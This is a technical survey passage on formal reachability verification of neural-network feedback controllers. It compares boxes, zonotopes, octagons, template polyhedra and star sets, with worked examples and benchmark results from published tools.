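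Even the per-face methods bound the plant and the controller separately. Suppose the plant adds x₂ to the rate of change of x₁, and the controller subtracts 0.9x₂. The net effect is 0.1x₂, but separate bounds allow for 1.9 times the radius of x₂. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, add the two linear effects before taking the worst case. For linear plants, they prove that the resulting boxes lie inside those from separate bounds. For nonlinear plants, the method also needs bounds on the plant's derivatives, so it usually takes longer, though the group ran its tool on examples with up to 200 state variables.

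### What the hardware contributes

Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024) measured how much parallel hardware helps in *immrax*, a newer tool than the group's ReachMM. They verified a vehicle with four state variables and a neural network controller. The starting positions formed a square 0.1 wide, and heading and speed each varied by 0.02. They split this set into up to 1,296 boxes and ran the analysis on a desktop computer with a consumer graphics card.

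| Boxes | ReachMM, CPU | immrax, CPU | immrax, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 s | 0.011 s | 0.018 s |
| 16 | 0.69 s | 0.14 s | 0.021 s |
| 256 | 11.0 s | 1.44 s | 0.049 s |
| 1,296 | 55.8 s | 11.1 s | 0.198 s |

On the GPU, processing 1,296 boxes took only 11 times as long as processing one. But a single box was enough to prove that the vehicle avoids the obstacle, so in this experiment splitting gave a tighter set without proving anything new. The times also exclude compilation, which can be slow. In the paper's other example, which optimises a pendulum controller, setup and compilation took 148 seconds and the optimisation took 2.6 seconds.

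These runs also have a gap in soundness, because the theorem applies to the exact solution of the embedding system and the runs used Euler's method, which only approximates it. The 2024 version of immrax did not bound rounding errors either. A more accurate integration method, which took 1.13 seconds for the 1,296 boxes on the GPU, reduces the integration error but doesn't bound it.

A method can be fast without using a GPU or losing precision. For a linear quadrotor model with six state variables, Jafarpour and colleagues computed boxes in 0.047 seconds. An earlier method designed for linear systems took 0.113 seconds on the same computer and gave very similar boxes.

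### Linear bounds for the network, polynomials for the plant

According to Sasaki and colleagues, CROWN-Reach bounds the network with CROWN or α-CROWN, then combines the resulting linear bounds symbolically with Taylor models of the plant. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an error interval, so it preserves the state's dependence on the starting point from one control period to the next.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, which makes a similar combination, requires the upper and lower bounds to have the same slope, so that together they form one linear function plus an interval. If a verifier imposes this on every neuron, α must be 0.5 in the one-dimensional loop. The radius is then 0.75 and can't be reduced to 0.5.

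The plant also limits the speed. CROWN-Reach can bound the network on a GPU, but it computes the plant's Taylor models on a CPU. The twelve-variable quadrotor required 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes.

### Lost correlations between steps

Critics object that passing a box from one step to the next discards how the state variables vary together. Jafarpour and colleagues accept this criticism of the crudest methods. Giving the plant the full range of actions, they write, "essentially treats neural networks controllers as adversaries" that can pick the worst action at every state. They reply that linear bounds preserve how the controller responds to the state within each step, and that splitting reduces the wrapping between steps.

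The rotating square illustrates how much computation the second part requires. With steps of 45 degrees, a box grows 16-fold per turn. If the verifier cuts the square into k pieces along each axis and tracks them separately, each piece still grows 16-fold but starts at 1/k of the width, so after one turn the pieces together span 1 + 15/k times the original width. Keeping the growth to a factor of 2 takes 225 boxes for one turn and about 65,000 for two. Enclosing everything in one box and splitting it again, which worked well for the one-dimensional loop, does not help here because the enclosing box already includes the extra area that wrapping adds. Splitting can therefore control the growth for a few turns, but a system that oscillates for a long time needs another method.

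One way to tighten the box is to add variables. Jafarpour and colleagues can extend the state with linear combinations of its coordinates, such as the gap between two cars, and use bounds on those combinations to trim the box. With x + y and x − y added, the box becomes an octagon, which fits the square exactly at every 45-degree step. The developers of immrax have since moved further in this direction. Of the six results they submitted to the 2026 competition, five used polytopes and only the one for cruise control used the interval method.

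Another remedy is to build several steps into one graph and substitute back to the original starting set. For a linear plant this removes wrapping completely, because the bounds then depend on |Tᵏ| instead of |T|ᵏ. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* builds such a multi-step graph for planning but handles reachability one step at a time, probably to save computing time. The 50 periods of the cruise-control benchmark would form a 250-layer network, and because CROWN's running time grows with the square of the depth, bounding it would take about 50 times as long as 50 separate passes.

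Some safety claims can be proved by analyzing a single step. If the loop maps [−1, 1] into itself, a state that starts there stays there forever, so the analysis doesn't have to pass a set from one step to the next. In the one-dimensional example, plain intervals on two pieces are enough to prove this. Most of the control applications in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* involve one-step conditions like this, such as the condition that some function V of the state decreases at every step.

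Boxes can be used to prove that a region of another shape is safe. Under a 45-degree rotation that also shrinks the state by 10%, every disc around the origin is invariant but no box is. α,β-CROWN can verify that a disc is invariant by covering it with small boxes and checking, on each one, that every state either lies outside the disc or moves closer to the centre. Because the boxes only split up the check, their corners are never added to the set for the next step.

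## The case for zonotopes

A zonotope's edges can point in any direction, so unlike a box, it can rotate with the plant's state and represent how variables move together. Computing with it takes little more than matrix multiplication. Proponents consider it the best compromise for a fixed amount of computation, because it needs more computation than a box but never an optimisation solver.

Girard (2005), in *Reachability of Uncertain Linear Systems Using Zonotopes*, applied zonotopes to plants, the physical systems that controllers act on. Timon Gehr, Gagandeep Singh, Martin Vechev and colleagues at ETH Zurich applied them to neural networks in 2018.

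### Zonotope arithmetic

A zonotope is the set of all points

x = c + e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + … + eₚgₚ, with every eᵢ between −1 and 1.

The vector c is the centre and the vectors g₁ to gₚ are the generators. Each factor eᵢ stands for one source of variation. In the plane, two generators make a parallelogram and three usually make a hexagon. A box is a zonotope with one generator along each axis.

A linear layer or a linear plant step turns x into Wx + b. The verifier computes the new centre Wc + b and multiplies every generator by W. The result is exact and has no more generators than before.

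How the verifier adds two quantities depends on whether they share factors. If they are independent, like a state and a disturbance, it adds the centres and lists the generators of both. If they share factors, it adds the generators that belong to the same factor, so x = e and u = −0.5e add up to 0.5e.

Linear plants with a bounded disturbance need only these operations. At each step, the verifier multiplies the generators by the plant's matrix and appends the disturbance's generators. *Reachability Analysis of Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters and Inputs* (Althoff, Stursberg and Buss) uses sequences of zonotopes to analyze linear plants with up to 100 state variables within a few seconds, even though the plants' coefficients are known only to within intervals.

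Checking a linear safety claim is just as simple, because the largest value of h·x over the zonotope is h·c plus the sum of all |h·gᵢ|. Lemesle and colleagues give an example with two network outputs, y₀ = 3e₀ + 2e₁ − 2 and y₁ = e₀ + 2e₁. Their separate ranges, [−7, 3] and [−3, 3], overlap, so the ranges alone cannot prove that y₀ never exceeds y₁. The difference y₀ − y₁ = 2e₀ − 2 lies in [−4, 0], which proves it. The cruise-control claim has the same form, since it compares the gap between two cars with a multiple of the rear car's speed.

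Shared factors also help when a controller holds its action constant while the plant takes several steps. In an example from Trapiello and colleagues, the plant computes x₁ = −x₀ + u and then x₂ = −x₁ + u, with x₀ and u both in [−1, 1]. The u terms cancel, so x₂ = x₀. Zonotopes with labelled factors give [−1, 1], but treating the sets as independent at each step gives [−3, 3].

Nonlinear plants need an approximation. In *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization*, Althoff, Stursberg and Buss replace the plant with a linear one around the current set, bound the resulting error, and add it as an uncertain input. If the error becomes too large, they split the set.

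Products can also have their own rule. In the unicycle's term vc, with v = 1.5 + 0.5a and c = 0.75 + 0.25b, multiplying out gives

vc = 1.125 + 0.375a + 0.375b + 0.125ab.

The last term is not linear, so the verifier replaces ab with a new independent factor. The resulting range is [0.25, 2], wider than the exact range [0.5, 2] that interval multiplication gives. Unlike the interval, though, the zonotope still records how the product varies with v and c.

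### The ReLU rule

Suppose a ReLU's input x lies between l < 0 and u > 0. A zonotope can enclose the neuron's graph only in a strip between two parallel lines, so the verifier has to choose their slope λ.

1. For a slope between 0 and 1, look at the difference ReLU(x) − λx. It is −λl at the left end, 0 at the kink and (1 − λ)u at the right end.
2. The lower line therefore passes through the kink, and the strip is as high as the larger of −λl and (1 − λ)u.
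3. The first of these rises with λ and the second falls, so the strip is lowest where they are equal. That happens at λ = u/(u − l), and the height is then −ul/(u − l).
4. Half of this height is μ = −ul/(2(u − l)). The line through the middle of the strip is λx + μ, and a new factor moves the output up or down by at most μ.

The rule is therefore

ReLU(x) → λx + μ + μ·e_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

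*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) proves that this strip has the smallest area of any that changes only the neuron's own output. The paper's verifier, DeepZ, applies the rule one neuron at a time, and each application takes time proportional to the number of factors. Stable ReLU neurons need no new factor, but sigmoid and tanh neurons need one whenever their input interval has nonzero width.

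### The loop with two neurons

In the one-dimensional loop, the next state is x − 0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x), and x starts in [−1, 1]. Write the starting state as x = e. Both neurons are unstable with l = −1 and u = 1, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25:

ReLU(x) → 0.5e + 0.25 + 0.25a

ReLU(−x) → −0.5e + 0.25 + 0.25b

The action is then −0.5e − 0.125a + 0.125b, and adding the state gives

x′ = 0.5e − 0.125a + 0.125b.

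The radius is 0.5 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.75. By the same calculation, the set shrinks by a quarter at every later step, and its radius is about 0.056 after ten steps. The zonotope shows that the loop is stable, while one unsplit interval grows to 58.

| | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−1.5, 1.5] |
| Zonotope | [−0.75, 0.75] | [−0.75, 0.75] |
| True set | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] |

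The zonotope gives a wider range for the action than intervals do, but a much narrower range for the next state. Comparing network verifiers by output range alone would therefore favour the wrong method for this loop.

The remaining error comes from treating the neurons separately. Both a and b equal 2|x| − 1, so they would cancel if the verifier tracked this equality. PyRAT avoids a similar loss when it converts a layer that takes the maximum of two numbers. An earlier conversion wrote max(p, q) as ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q) − ReLU(−q). Lemesle and colleagues replace the last two terms with q, which is exactly equal to them and adds no factors.

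Minimising the area of each strip doesn't always minimise the final range either. With λ = 1 the strips are twice as high, but x′ becomes −0.25a + 0.25b and its radius is 0.5, the true value. Finding such slopes in a real network requires a search like α-CROWN's. The fixed rule is appealing because it doesn't need a search.

### Generators accumulate

Every unstable neuron adds a generator each time the set passes through the network. With 200 unstable neurons and 50 control periods, the zonotope has 10,000 generators, even if the plant has only six state variables. Nonlinear operations in the plant add more. Storing the generators is easy, but each one must pass through every layer in every later period, so the total work grows with the square of the horizon.

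Verifiers therefore limit the number of generators by order reduction. Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff, in *Methods for Order Reduction of Zonotopes*, compare ways of doing this. Girard's method is one of the simplest. To keep at most p generators in n dimensions:

1. For each generator, add up the absolute values of its entries and subtract the largest one. This score is zero for a generator parallel to an axis.
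2. Keep the p − n generators with the highest scores.
3. Enclose the rest in a box by adding up their absolute values in each coordinate.
4. Add the box back as n generators, one along each axis.

For example, reducing the generators (1, 0.5), (0.2, 0.1), (0.1, −0.2) and (0, 0.3) to three keeps the first and replaces the others with (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.6). The range of each coordinate stays the same, ±1.3 for the first and ±1.1 for the second, but the range of their difference grows from ±1.2 to ±1.4.

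This loss is the wrapping effect again. If the plant then rotates the set by 45 degrees, the extra width along the diagonal becomes extra width in a coordinate. Keeping more of the old generators reduces this growth, and if the verifier keeps none of them, the zonotope becomes a box.

The one-dimensional loop is an exception because all its generators lie on the same line, so the verifier can merge them into one generator of length 0.75 without enlarging the set. Discarding the older factors loses no precision, because the next state depends only on the current one. With several state variables, merging usually changes the set's shape.

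A cap on the number of factors makes the running time predictable. Trapiello and colleagues set the cap at 200 and ran several competition benchmarks on a laptop. They verified the cruise control in 0.095 seconds without splitting the starting box. The analysis took 1.5 seconds on another benchmark, which has four state variables and a controller with three layers of 100 neurons. That controller acts once per second for 20 seconds, during which the plant takes 20,000 steps.

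These figures come from discrete-time versions of the plants, which Trapiello and colleagues made with Euler's method. The proofs don't cover the error of that approximation, so the running times are not directly comparable with those of tools that verify the continuous plant. The method also failed at first on one double pendulum problem, in which all four state variables start between 1 and 1.3, because the accumulated error grew too large for a proof. Splitting the starting set into 20 pieces solved it in 5.12 seconds. The lengths of the generators helped the researchers choose the splits, because they indicate which starting variable contributes most to the final set.

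### Early results on neural networks

In 2018 the main alternative to simple sets was exact solving, which worked only for small networks. In *AI2*, Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018) tested whether zonotopes could handle larger ones. They trained image classifiers and checked whether brightening some pixels could change a classifier's answer. With ten images and six brightness limits, there were 60 claims to verify for each network.

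On a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons, boxes proved 11 claims and zonotopes proved 43. The exact solver Reluplex, given an hour per claim, disproved some but proved none. General polyhedra, which can have faces in any direction, took days even on the smallest networks. Zonotopes averaged less than 10 seconds per claim. On a network of the same size that classified colour photographs, zonotopes had a smaller lead, proving 35 claims while boxes proved 25.

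AI2 could also use up to 64 zonotopes at once, but this raised the total on the digit classifier only from 43 to 45. AI2 handled each unstable ReLU by cutting the zonotope at zero, processing the two parts separately and enclosing the results in a new shape. This was slow and imprecise, and DeepZ replaced it with the strip rule.

Singh and colleagues found DeepZ faster and much more precise than AI2. DeepZ was exactly as precise as Fast-Lin, a verifier based on linear bounds, and up to 2.5 times as fast. The equal precision makes sense because Fast-Lin also bounds each ReLU between parallel lines. DeepZ passes a zonotope forwards through the network, but it gives each relaxation error its own factor, so errors can still cancel in later layers.

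The largest network on which Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ had 88,500 hidden neurons. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1, DeepZ proved 97% of the claims about this network, taking 133 seconds on average. However, they had trained the network with a method designed to make proofs easier. On a smaller network trained the same way, larger pixel changes made more neurons unstable. Tripling the allowed change raised the average time from 5 to 17 seconds and reduced the share of proved claims from 97% to 37%.

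These experiments established that zonotopes scale to large networks, but they involved only a single pass through a classifier, not a closed loop.

### Zonotopes in current tools

Network verifiers have since moved towards combining domains. PyRAT runs boxes alongside zonotopes by default and intersects the bounds at ReLU layers. It came second in the 2024 competition for network verifiers, behind α,β-CROWN, which had won every year since 2021. PyRAT also uses other domains and splitting, so its ranking is weak evidence about zonotopes alone, but the winner's record counts against the view that zonotopes are the best choice for networks in isolation.

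The ETH group's software collection, *ERAN*, includes DeepZ, DeepPoly (which uses linear bounds) and RefineZono, which adds optimisation solvers to DeepZ for more precision. ERAN accounts for rounding errors except in those solvers, so avoiding the solvers can make a proof more trustworthy as well as faster.

For closed loops, JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. The zonotopes it passes between the two have twice as many generators as state variables, which limits the computation needed for each exchange but loses some information about how the action depends on the state. Its proof for the double pendulum suggests that a precise treatment of the plant can partly make up for this loss.

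Zonotopes can also be fast enough to use in large numbers. Goubault and Putot, who use JuliaReach's set library, estimated how likely an ACAS Xu network is to violate a specification. They split the range of its five inputs into 600,000 cells and analysed each with a zonotope, which took 46 seconds for one of the networks. Splitting can therefore be practical with zonotopes as well as boxes, although 600,000 cells would take far longer if each went through a 50-step loop.

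### Negative outputs and cuts

The ReLU rule admits negative outputs, which a ReLU can never produce. With an input in [−1, 1], the zonotope's output range is [−0.5, 1]. Suppose a neuron in the next layer adds 0.2 to this output. Its true input is always positive, so it is stable, but the zonotope allows inputs down to −0.3. The verifier then treats the neuron as unstable and adds another error.

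A horizontal strip, with λ = 0, would remove the negative outputs but also the link to the input, so the radius after one step of the one-dimensional loop would be 1.5 again. Keeping a box alongside the zonotope gives the correct range for each neuron and preserves the link, but the zonotope still contains the impossible combinations of inputs and outputs.

Cutting a zonotope causes a similar problem. Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so half of one is usually not a zonotope. For example, cutting a square along its diagonal leaves two triangles, and the smallest zonotope around either triangle has the same area as the whole square, so the cut does not reduce the area of each piece the verifier must handle unless it uses another shape.

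Cuts by a half-space arise when a plant changes its equations at a boundary, when a controller selects the advisory with the highest score, or when a verifier splits an unstable neuron into its positive and negative cases. Checking whether a zonotope touches the half-space takes only a sum, but continuing with the part inside it requires an over-approximation.

Constrained zonotopes limit which combinations of factors may occur, so they can represent these cuts exactly and exclude the negative outputs. Finding a variable's range then requires solving an optimisation problem instead of adding up absolute values.

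## The case for choosing the directions: octagons and template polyhedra

If a verifier has to solve an optimisation problem for every range, its user may as well choose which ranges to compute. Supporters of octagons and template polyhedra compute tight bounds on the quantities that the safety claim depends on, such as the gap between the two cars in the cruise control example, and accept loose bounds on the rest.

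Miné designed octagons in *The Octagon Abstract Domain*, and Sankaranarayanan, Sipma and Manna designed template polyhedra in *Scalable Analysis of Linear Systems using Mathematical Programming*. Both shapes were designed to analyse computer programs. Edoardo Bacci, Mirco Giacobbe and David Parker applied template polyhedra to learned controllers in 2021.

One well-chosen direction can decide whether a proof succeeds. Suppose two cars drive at constant speeds between 20 and 30 metres per second, their speeds differ by at most 1, and the gap between them starts between 50 and 60 metres. After 5 seconds, the gap is at least 45 metres. A box bounds each speed separately, so it includes the case where the front car drives at 20 and the rear car at 30, which can reduce the gap to 0. Storing a bound on the speed difference rules out this case.

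### Octagons

An octagon bounds every variable, and also the sum and difference of every pair of variables. Its constraints have the form

±x ± y ≤ c.

In the plane, an octagon has at most eight edges. With n variables, it has 2n² constraints, compared with 2n for a box. The six-variable cruise control needs 72 constraints instead of 12, and the twelve-variable quadrotor needs 288 instead of 24.

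To store octagon constraints, Miné gives each variable y a second variable y′ that stands for −y. The constraint x + y ≤ c then becomes x − y′ ≤ c, which bounds a difference. For n variables, a table with 2n rows and 2n columns holds these bounds, so memory grows with the square of n.

Some constraints imply tighter versions of others. If x − y ≤ 3 and y − z ≤ 2, then x − z ≤ 5, so a table entry of 8 for x − z can be lowered to 5. Finding the tightest value for every pair is the same problem as finding the shortest route between every pair of towns, with constraints as roads and the numbers c as their lengths. The standard algorithm takes time proportional to n³. Octagons also need a rule that combines bounds on single variables, because x ≤ a and y ≤ b imply x + y ≤ a + b. This tightening is called closure, and it also shows whether the octagon is empty. When only one constraint has been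 added, the algorithms in *Incrementally Closing Octagons* (2016) restore closure in time proportional to n².

General polyhedra are more flexible, but according to Miné, their memory use in practice grows exponentially with the number of variables. Octagons are a compromise, and they handle some cuts that zonotopes handle badly. Cutting a square along its diagonal adds the constraint x ≤ y, which is octagonal, so an octagon represents each triangle exactly. Hexatopes and octatopes place similar constraints on the factors of a zonotope instead of on the state.

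An octagon's fixed coefficients can still make it too imprecise to prove the safety claim. The cruise-control specification requires a gap of at least 10 + 1.4v, where v is the rear car's speed. No octagonal constraint can express this, because it involves three variables, one of them with a coefficient of 1.4. Suppose a controller keeps the gap at exactly 12 + 1.4v, with v between 20 and 30 and the front car anywhere between positions 100 and 200. The system is safe by a margin of 2, but the tightest octagon around these states also contains an unsafe state, with the front car at 190, the rear car at 150 and v = 30. The gap there is 40, and the specification requires 52.

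### Templates

A template polyhedron lets the user choose the directions. The user fixes a list of vectors d₁, …, dₘ, the template, and the verifier stores one number for each: the largest value bᵢ that dᵢ·x takes anywhere in the set. The enclosure consists of all points x with

dᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ for every i.

Boxes are template polyhedra with two opposite directions per variable, and octagons add the sums and differences of pairs of variables. For the cruise control, the user can add the direction "rear position + 1.4 × rear speed − front position". In the example above, its largest value is −12, which proves the claim because any value up to −10 is safe.

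Fixing the directions makes most operations simple. To enclose two template polyhedra in one, the verifier takes the larger bound in each direction. To intersect them, it takes the smaller bound in each direction and then tightens the result. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tighten the bounds with linear programs, one per direction, and show that the number and size of these programs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. A bound can also be infinite, so the set can be unbounded in directions that don't matter.

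One reason template polyhedra are still used is that they are easy to intersect. *A Cegar-centric Bounded Reachability Analysis for Compositional Affine Hybrid Systems* (2025) analyses plants that switch between sets of equations. Its algorithm first describes each set of reachable states by a function that returns the set's extent in any direction. Intersecting sets in that form is slow, so the algorithm converts them to template polyhedra, which loses some precision.

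Templates suffer from the wrapping effect whenever the true set turns away from the chosen directions. An octagon grows about sevenfold during a full rotation in 10-degree steps, and extra directions reduce this growth but rarely remove it. For a linear plant x′ = Ax, a user can remove it by working backwards from the claim and giving each step its own template. Since d·x′ = (Aᵀd)·x, a bound in direction d at the next step needs only a bound in direction Aᵀd now, so no precision is lost. A neural network is nonlinear, however, so no fixed list of directions is exact in general.

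### One optimisation per direction

Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker compute the next set by solving an optimisation problem for each direction d:

- maximise d·x′,
- where x lies in the current polyhedron,
- the action is what the network outputs for x, and
- x′ is the state that the plant reaches from x under that action.

The network's ReLUs are the hard part. For a ReLU y = max(0, x) whose input lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the verifier adds a variable z that may only be 0 or 1, and requires

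y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ x − l(1 − z), y ≤ uz.

The constraints force y = x when z is 1 and y = 0 when z is 0. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, for which good commercial solvers exist. A solver first lets every z take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve but the bound loose. It then fixes one z after another and drops any branch that cannot beat the best solution found so far. In the worst case, it still has to try every on/off pattern.

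In the one-dimensional loop from the earlier sections, the solver maximises and then minimises x − 0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x) over [−1, 1], using one integer program for each. The expression equals 0.5x whether only the first neuron is on (x > 0) or only the second is (x < 0). The other two patterns, both on and both off, allow only x = 0. The maximum is therefore 0.5 and the minimum is −0.5, which gives the true set, [−0.5, 0.5].

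A box computed like this is much tighter than one from interval arithmetic. For a linear plant, the step has no dependency loss or relaxation error. The only remaining error is the misfit between the true set and the template, which would still make the box around the rotating square grow.

The number of integer programs grows with the number of directions. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) computes a minimum and a maximum for each state variable at every step. Its version of the unicycle benchmark has four state variables, 50 steps and a network with 500 hidden neurons, so it needs 400 integer programs, each with up to 500 on/off variables for the network alone. An octagon would need 1,600 programs. The count multiplies again for controllers that choose from a list of actions. *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021) solves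 a separate program for each combination of direction, action, polyhedron and set of equations the plant can follow.

Nonlinear plants also need an approximation that fits into a linear program. Bacci divides the ranges of the relevant variables into small cells, bounds the plant on each cell with interval arithmetic, and adds integer variables that select a cell. Akinwande and colleagues instead bound the plant above and below with piecewise-linear functions.

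They also try to make each program easier to solve. CROWN's linear bounds give tighter values of l and u, which settle more neurons in advance and tighten the fractional problem. Numbering the pieces of the plant's bounds in binary lets 10 on/off variables cover 1,000 pieces. The program for each state variable leaves out equations that don't affect that variable. It can also cover two or more steps at once, which avoids the box in between but makes the program larger. The resulting tool, OvertPoly, outperformed CORA and an earlier integer-programming tool on discrete-time versions of the competition's benchmarks. The same paper describes the computation such methods need as often prohibitive, which is why many successful tools propagate sets instead.

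*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) avoids the integer variables by using CROWN to bound the next state along any directions the user supplies. This brings back relaxation error, but a backward pass through the network takes far less time than a search over on/off patterns.

### Three learned controllers compared

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) gives the most direct comparison of the shapes on learned controllers. Its controllers choose actions at random, using probabilities that the network assigns based on the state. The verifier computes an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps. A bound of 0 proves that the controller is safe for that many steps.

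They trained the controllers with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on three tasks:

- **Bouncing ball.** The controller can hit a ball downwards or do nothing. The ball loses 10% of its energy at each bounce and must not stop bouncing within 20 steps. It starts at a height between 5 and 9. Its starting velocity is between −0.1 and 0 in the small start set and between −1 and 1 in the large one.
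- **Cruise control.** The front car drives at a constant 28 metres per second, and the controller speeds up or slows down the rear car, which must not reach the front car within 7 steps. The gap starts between 3 and 10 metres and the rear car's speed between 26 and 32.
- **Inverted pendulum.** The controller pushes left, pushes right or does nothing. For 6 steps, the pole must stay within a range from which it can still return upright.

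The networks have two hidden layers, with 32 neurons each for the ball task and 64 each for the other tasks. The horizons are roughly the longest the verifier could handle in three hours.

The verifier starts with a polyhedron of states and solves two integer programs per action to bound that action's probability. If the range for any action is wider than a threshold φ, it samples 1,000 states to find where the controller's behaviour changes and cuts the polyhedron there, always parallel to one of the template's faces. It then computes where each piece can go under each action, and repeats the process up to the horizon. Finally, it computes the highest failure probability the bounds allow.

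To save time, the verifier can check whether a new polyhedron lies entirely inside an earlier one and, if so, reuse the earlier one instead of analysing the new one separately. This is sound but can loosen the bound on the failure probability. The table gives this bound, with the running time in minutes in brackets.

| Task | Shape | With check | Without check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, small start set, φ = 0.1 | Rectangles | 0 (1) | – |
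| | Octagons | 0 (2) | – |
| Ball, large start set, φ = 0.1 | Rectangles | 0.63 (30) | 0.006 (91) |
| | Octagons | 0 (33) | 0 (111) |
| Cruise control, φ = 0.33 | Rectangles | 0.084 (85) | 0.040 (176) |
| | Octagons | 0.078 (60) | 0.031 (152) |
| | Custom template | 0.47 (70) | 0.038 (113) |
| Cruise control, φ = 0.5 | Rectangles | 0.62 (29) | 0.17 (64) |
| | Octagons | 0.12 (30) | 0.12 (52) |
| | Custom template | 0.53 (34) | 0.16 (48) |
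| Pendulum, φ = 0.5 | Rectangles | 0.057 (71) | 0.057 (69) |
| | Octagons | timed out | timed out |

On the large ball problem, octagons proved safety in almost the same time that rectangles took to produce a nearly useless bound. On the cruise control problem, octagons were more precise than rectangles and, in most configurations, faster.

Octagons can be faster than rectangles because they need fewer pieces. They allow cuts in more directions, so the pieces can follow the boundary between regions where the controller behaves differently. With φ = 0.33 and the containment check, octagons needed 6,394 abstract states, 40% fewer than the 10,702 for rectangles, though each took about 18% longer to process. On the ball without the check, octagons reduced the number of states by only 28% and each one took about 70% longer, so the whole run was slower. Octagons could not handle the pendulum, which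 has three actions and strongly nonlinear dynamics.

Bacci and Parker sampled the states in which the controller would operate and tilted the faces of a custom template to match the boundary between the controller's decisions. In one region of the cruise-control problem that Bacci shows, intervals needed 450 pieces, octagons 334 and the tilted template only 25. The gain was much smaller over the whole analysis. Without the containment check, the template needed 13% fewer states than octagons with φ = 0.33 and slightly more with φ = 0.5.

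Those few pieces were large, and Bacci thinks the bound was loose because the containment check replaced many smaller polyhedra with the large ones that contained them. If a large one could reach the unsafe region, every state that led to a smaller one inside it was given the large one's failure probability. Switching off the check reduced the template's bound from 0.47 to 0.038, which fits this explanation. The rectangles' result on the ball seems to have the same cause, since the verifier did not cut the large rectangles further when the controller's probabilities hardly varied inside them.

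Most of the difference between 0.63 and 0 therefore comes from how rectangles interact with the containment check, since rectangles gave 0.006 without it. Octagons still have an advantage, because only 0 is a proof of safety, but it is much smaller than the difference between 0.63 and 0 suggests.

### Finding good directions

The tilted template matched where the controller's decision changes, but precision there does not necessarily help a safety proof. Choosing directions by hand from the physics can work better. For a version of the cruise control with six state variables, Bacci used eight directions to bound four quantities from above and below: the gap, the speed difference, the front car's speed and the rear car's acceleration. This choice follows the backward rule for linear plants. The next gap depends on the current gap and the speed difference, and the next speed difference depends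 on the acceleration.

The template leaves out the cars' absolute positions because both cars drive forwards forever, so an octagon that tracks their positions never stops changing. Boxes and octagons both failed on this problem. For a cart that balances a pole, Bacci similarly used an octagon over the pole's angle and angular velocity and ignored the cart's position. Both templates led to unbounded-time proofs for some of the controllers. Fewer directions can therefore prove more than a full octagon, but picking them requires understanding the plant well enough.

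A verifier can also learn directions from its own false alarms. Bogomolov, Frehse and colleagues, in *Counterexample-guided Refinement of Template Polyhedra*, start with an empty template and proceed as follows:

1. Run the analysis until it finds a path to danger.
2. Check by convex optimisation whether the real system can follow that path. If it can, the system is unsafe.
3. If it can't, the optimisation yields a half-space for each stage of the path, and together these show that the path is impossible.
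4. Add the directions of those half-spaces to the template and start again.

They tested this on systems that switch between modes, each with its own limits on how fast the variables can change. One was a line of five cars, each either cruising or slowing down, which gives 32 modes. The method took about a second to prove that the cars don't crash, using 64 directions, or two per mode. The full octagonal template has 50 directions per mode, 1,600 in total, and its analysis was still running after 24 hours. A tool that used general polyhedra took 22 seconds. For seven cars, the method needed 384 directions and about ten minutes, and both alternatives ran out of time.

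When a system is unsafe, the method's running time depends on how many false paths it has to rule out before it reaches a real one. On an unsafe version of the seven-car system, it ruled out six and finished in under a second, faster than octagons. On an unsafe clock-synchronisation protocol with 17 components, it ruled out 816 and took almost half an hour, while octagons found the violation in under two minutes.

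None of these systems contained a neural network, and a network would undermine the method's main guarantee. If the reachable sets are convex, a half-space that separates them from the unsafe states exists except in some degenerate cases. A controller that steers around an obstacle on both sides produces a set with a hole, and no half-space can separate that set from the obstacle, so the verifier would have to split the set first. Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker's method already produces unions of polyhedra, and Bacci names automatic refinement as a possible extension.

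In *Template polyhedra and bilinear optimization*, Becker, Gronski and colleagues treat the directions as unknowns. They start from a simple template and improve it by repeated optimisation until they can prove the desired property. This worked on a set of benchmarks, but the search can get stuck at a template that no further step improves, even though a better one may exist.

For learned controllers, people still choose the directions largely by hand. Bacci and Parker left automatic selection to future work, and the method in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* takes its directions as an input. An octagon is a reasonable default for a plant with few variables, but it needs 2n² directions for n variables, which becomes a computational burden as the plant grows. Good directions are also hardest to guess for large plants.

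## The case for exact sets: star sets and hybrid zonotopes

The weights of a ReLU network determine the faces of its output set, so a verifier can compute them and the user doesn't have to choose directions. Because the network is linear for each on/off pattern of its neurons, the true output set is a finite union of polytopes (bounded convex sets with flat faces). Supporters of exact sets want verifiers to compute this union and approximate only when it has too many pieces.

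Hoang-Dung Tran, Stanley Bak, Taylor Johnson and colleagues use star sets, which store the pieces of an exact set one by one. Trevor Bird, Herschel Pangborn, Neera Jain and Justin Koeln designed hybrid zonotopes, which store all the pieces in one object. Yuhao Zhang and Xiangru Xu use hybrid zonotopes to verify learned controllers.

### Operations on a star set

A star set consists of all points

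x = c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ, with Cα ≤ d.

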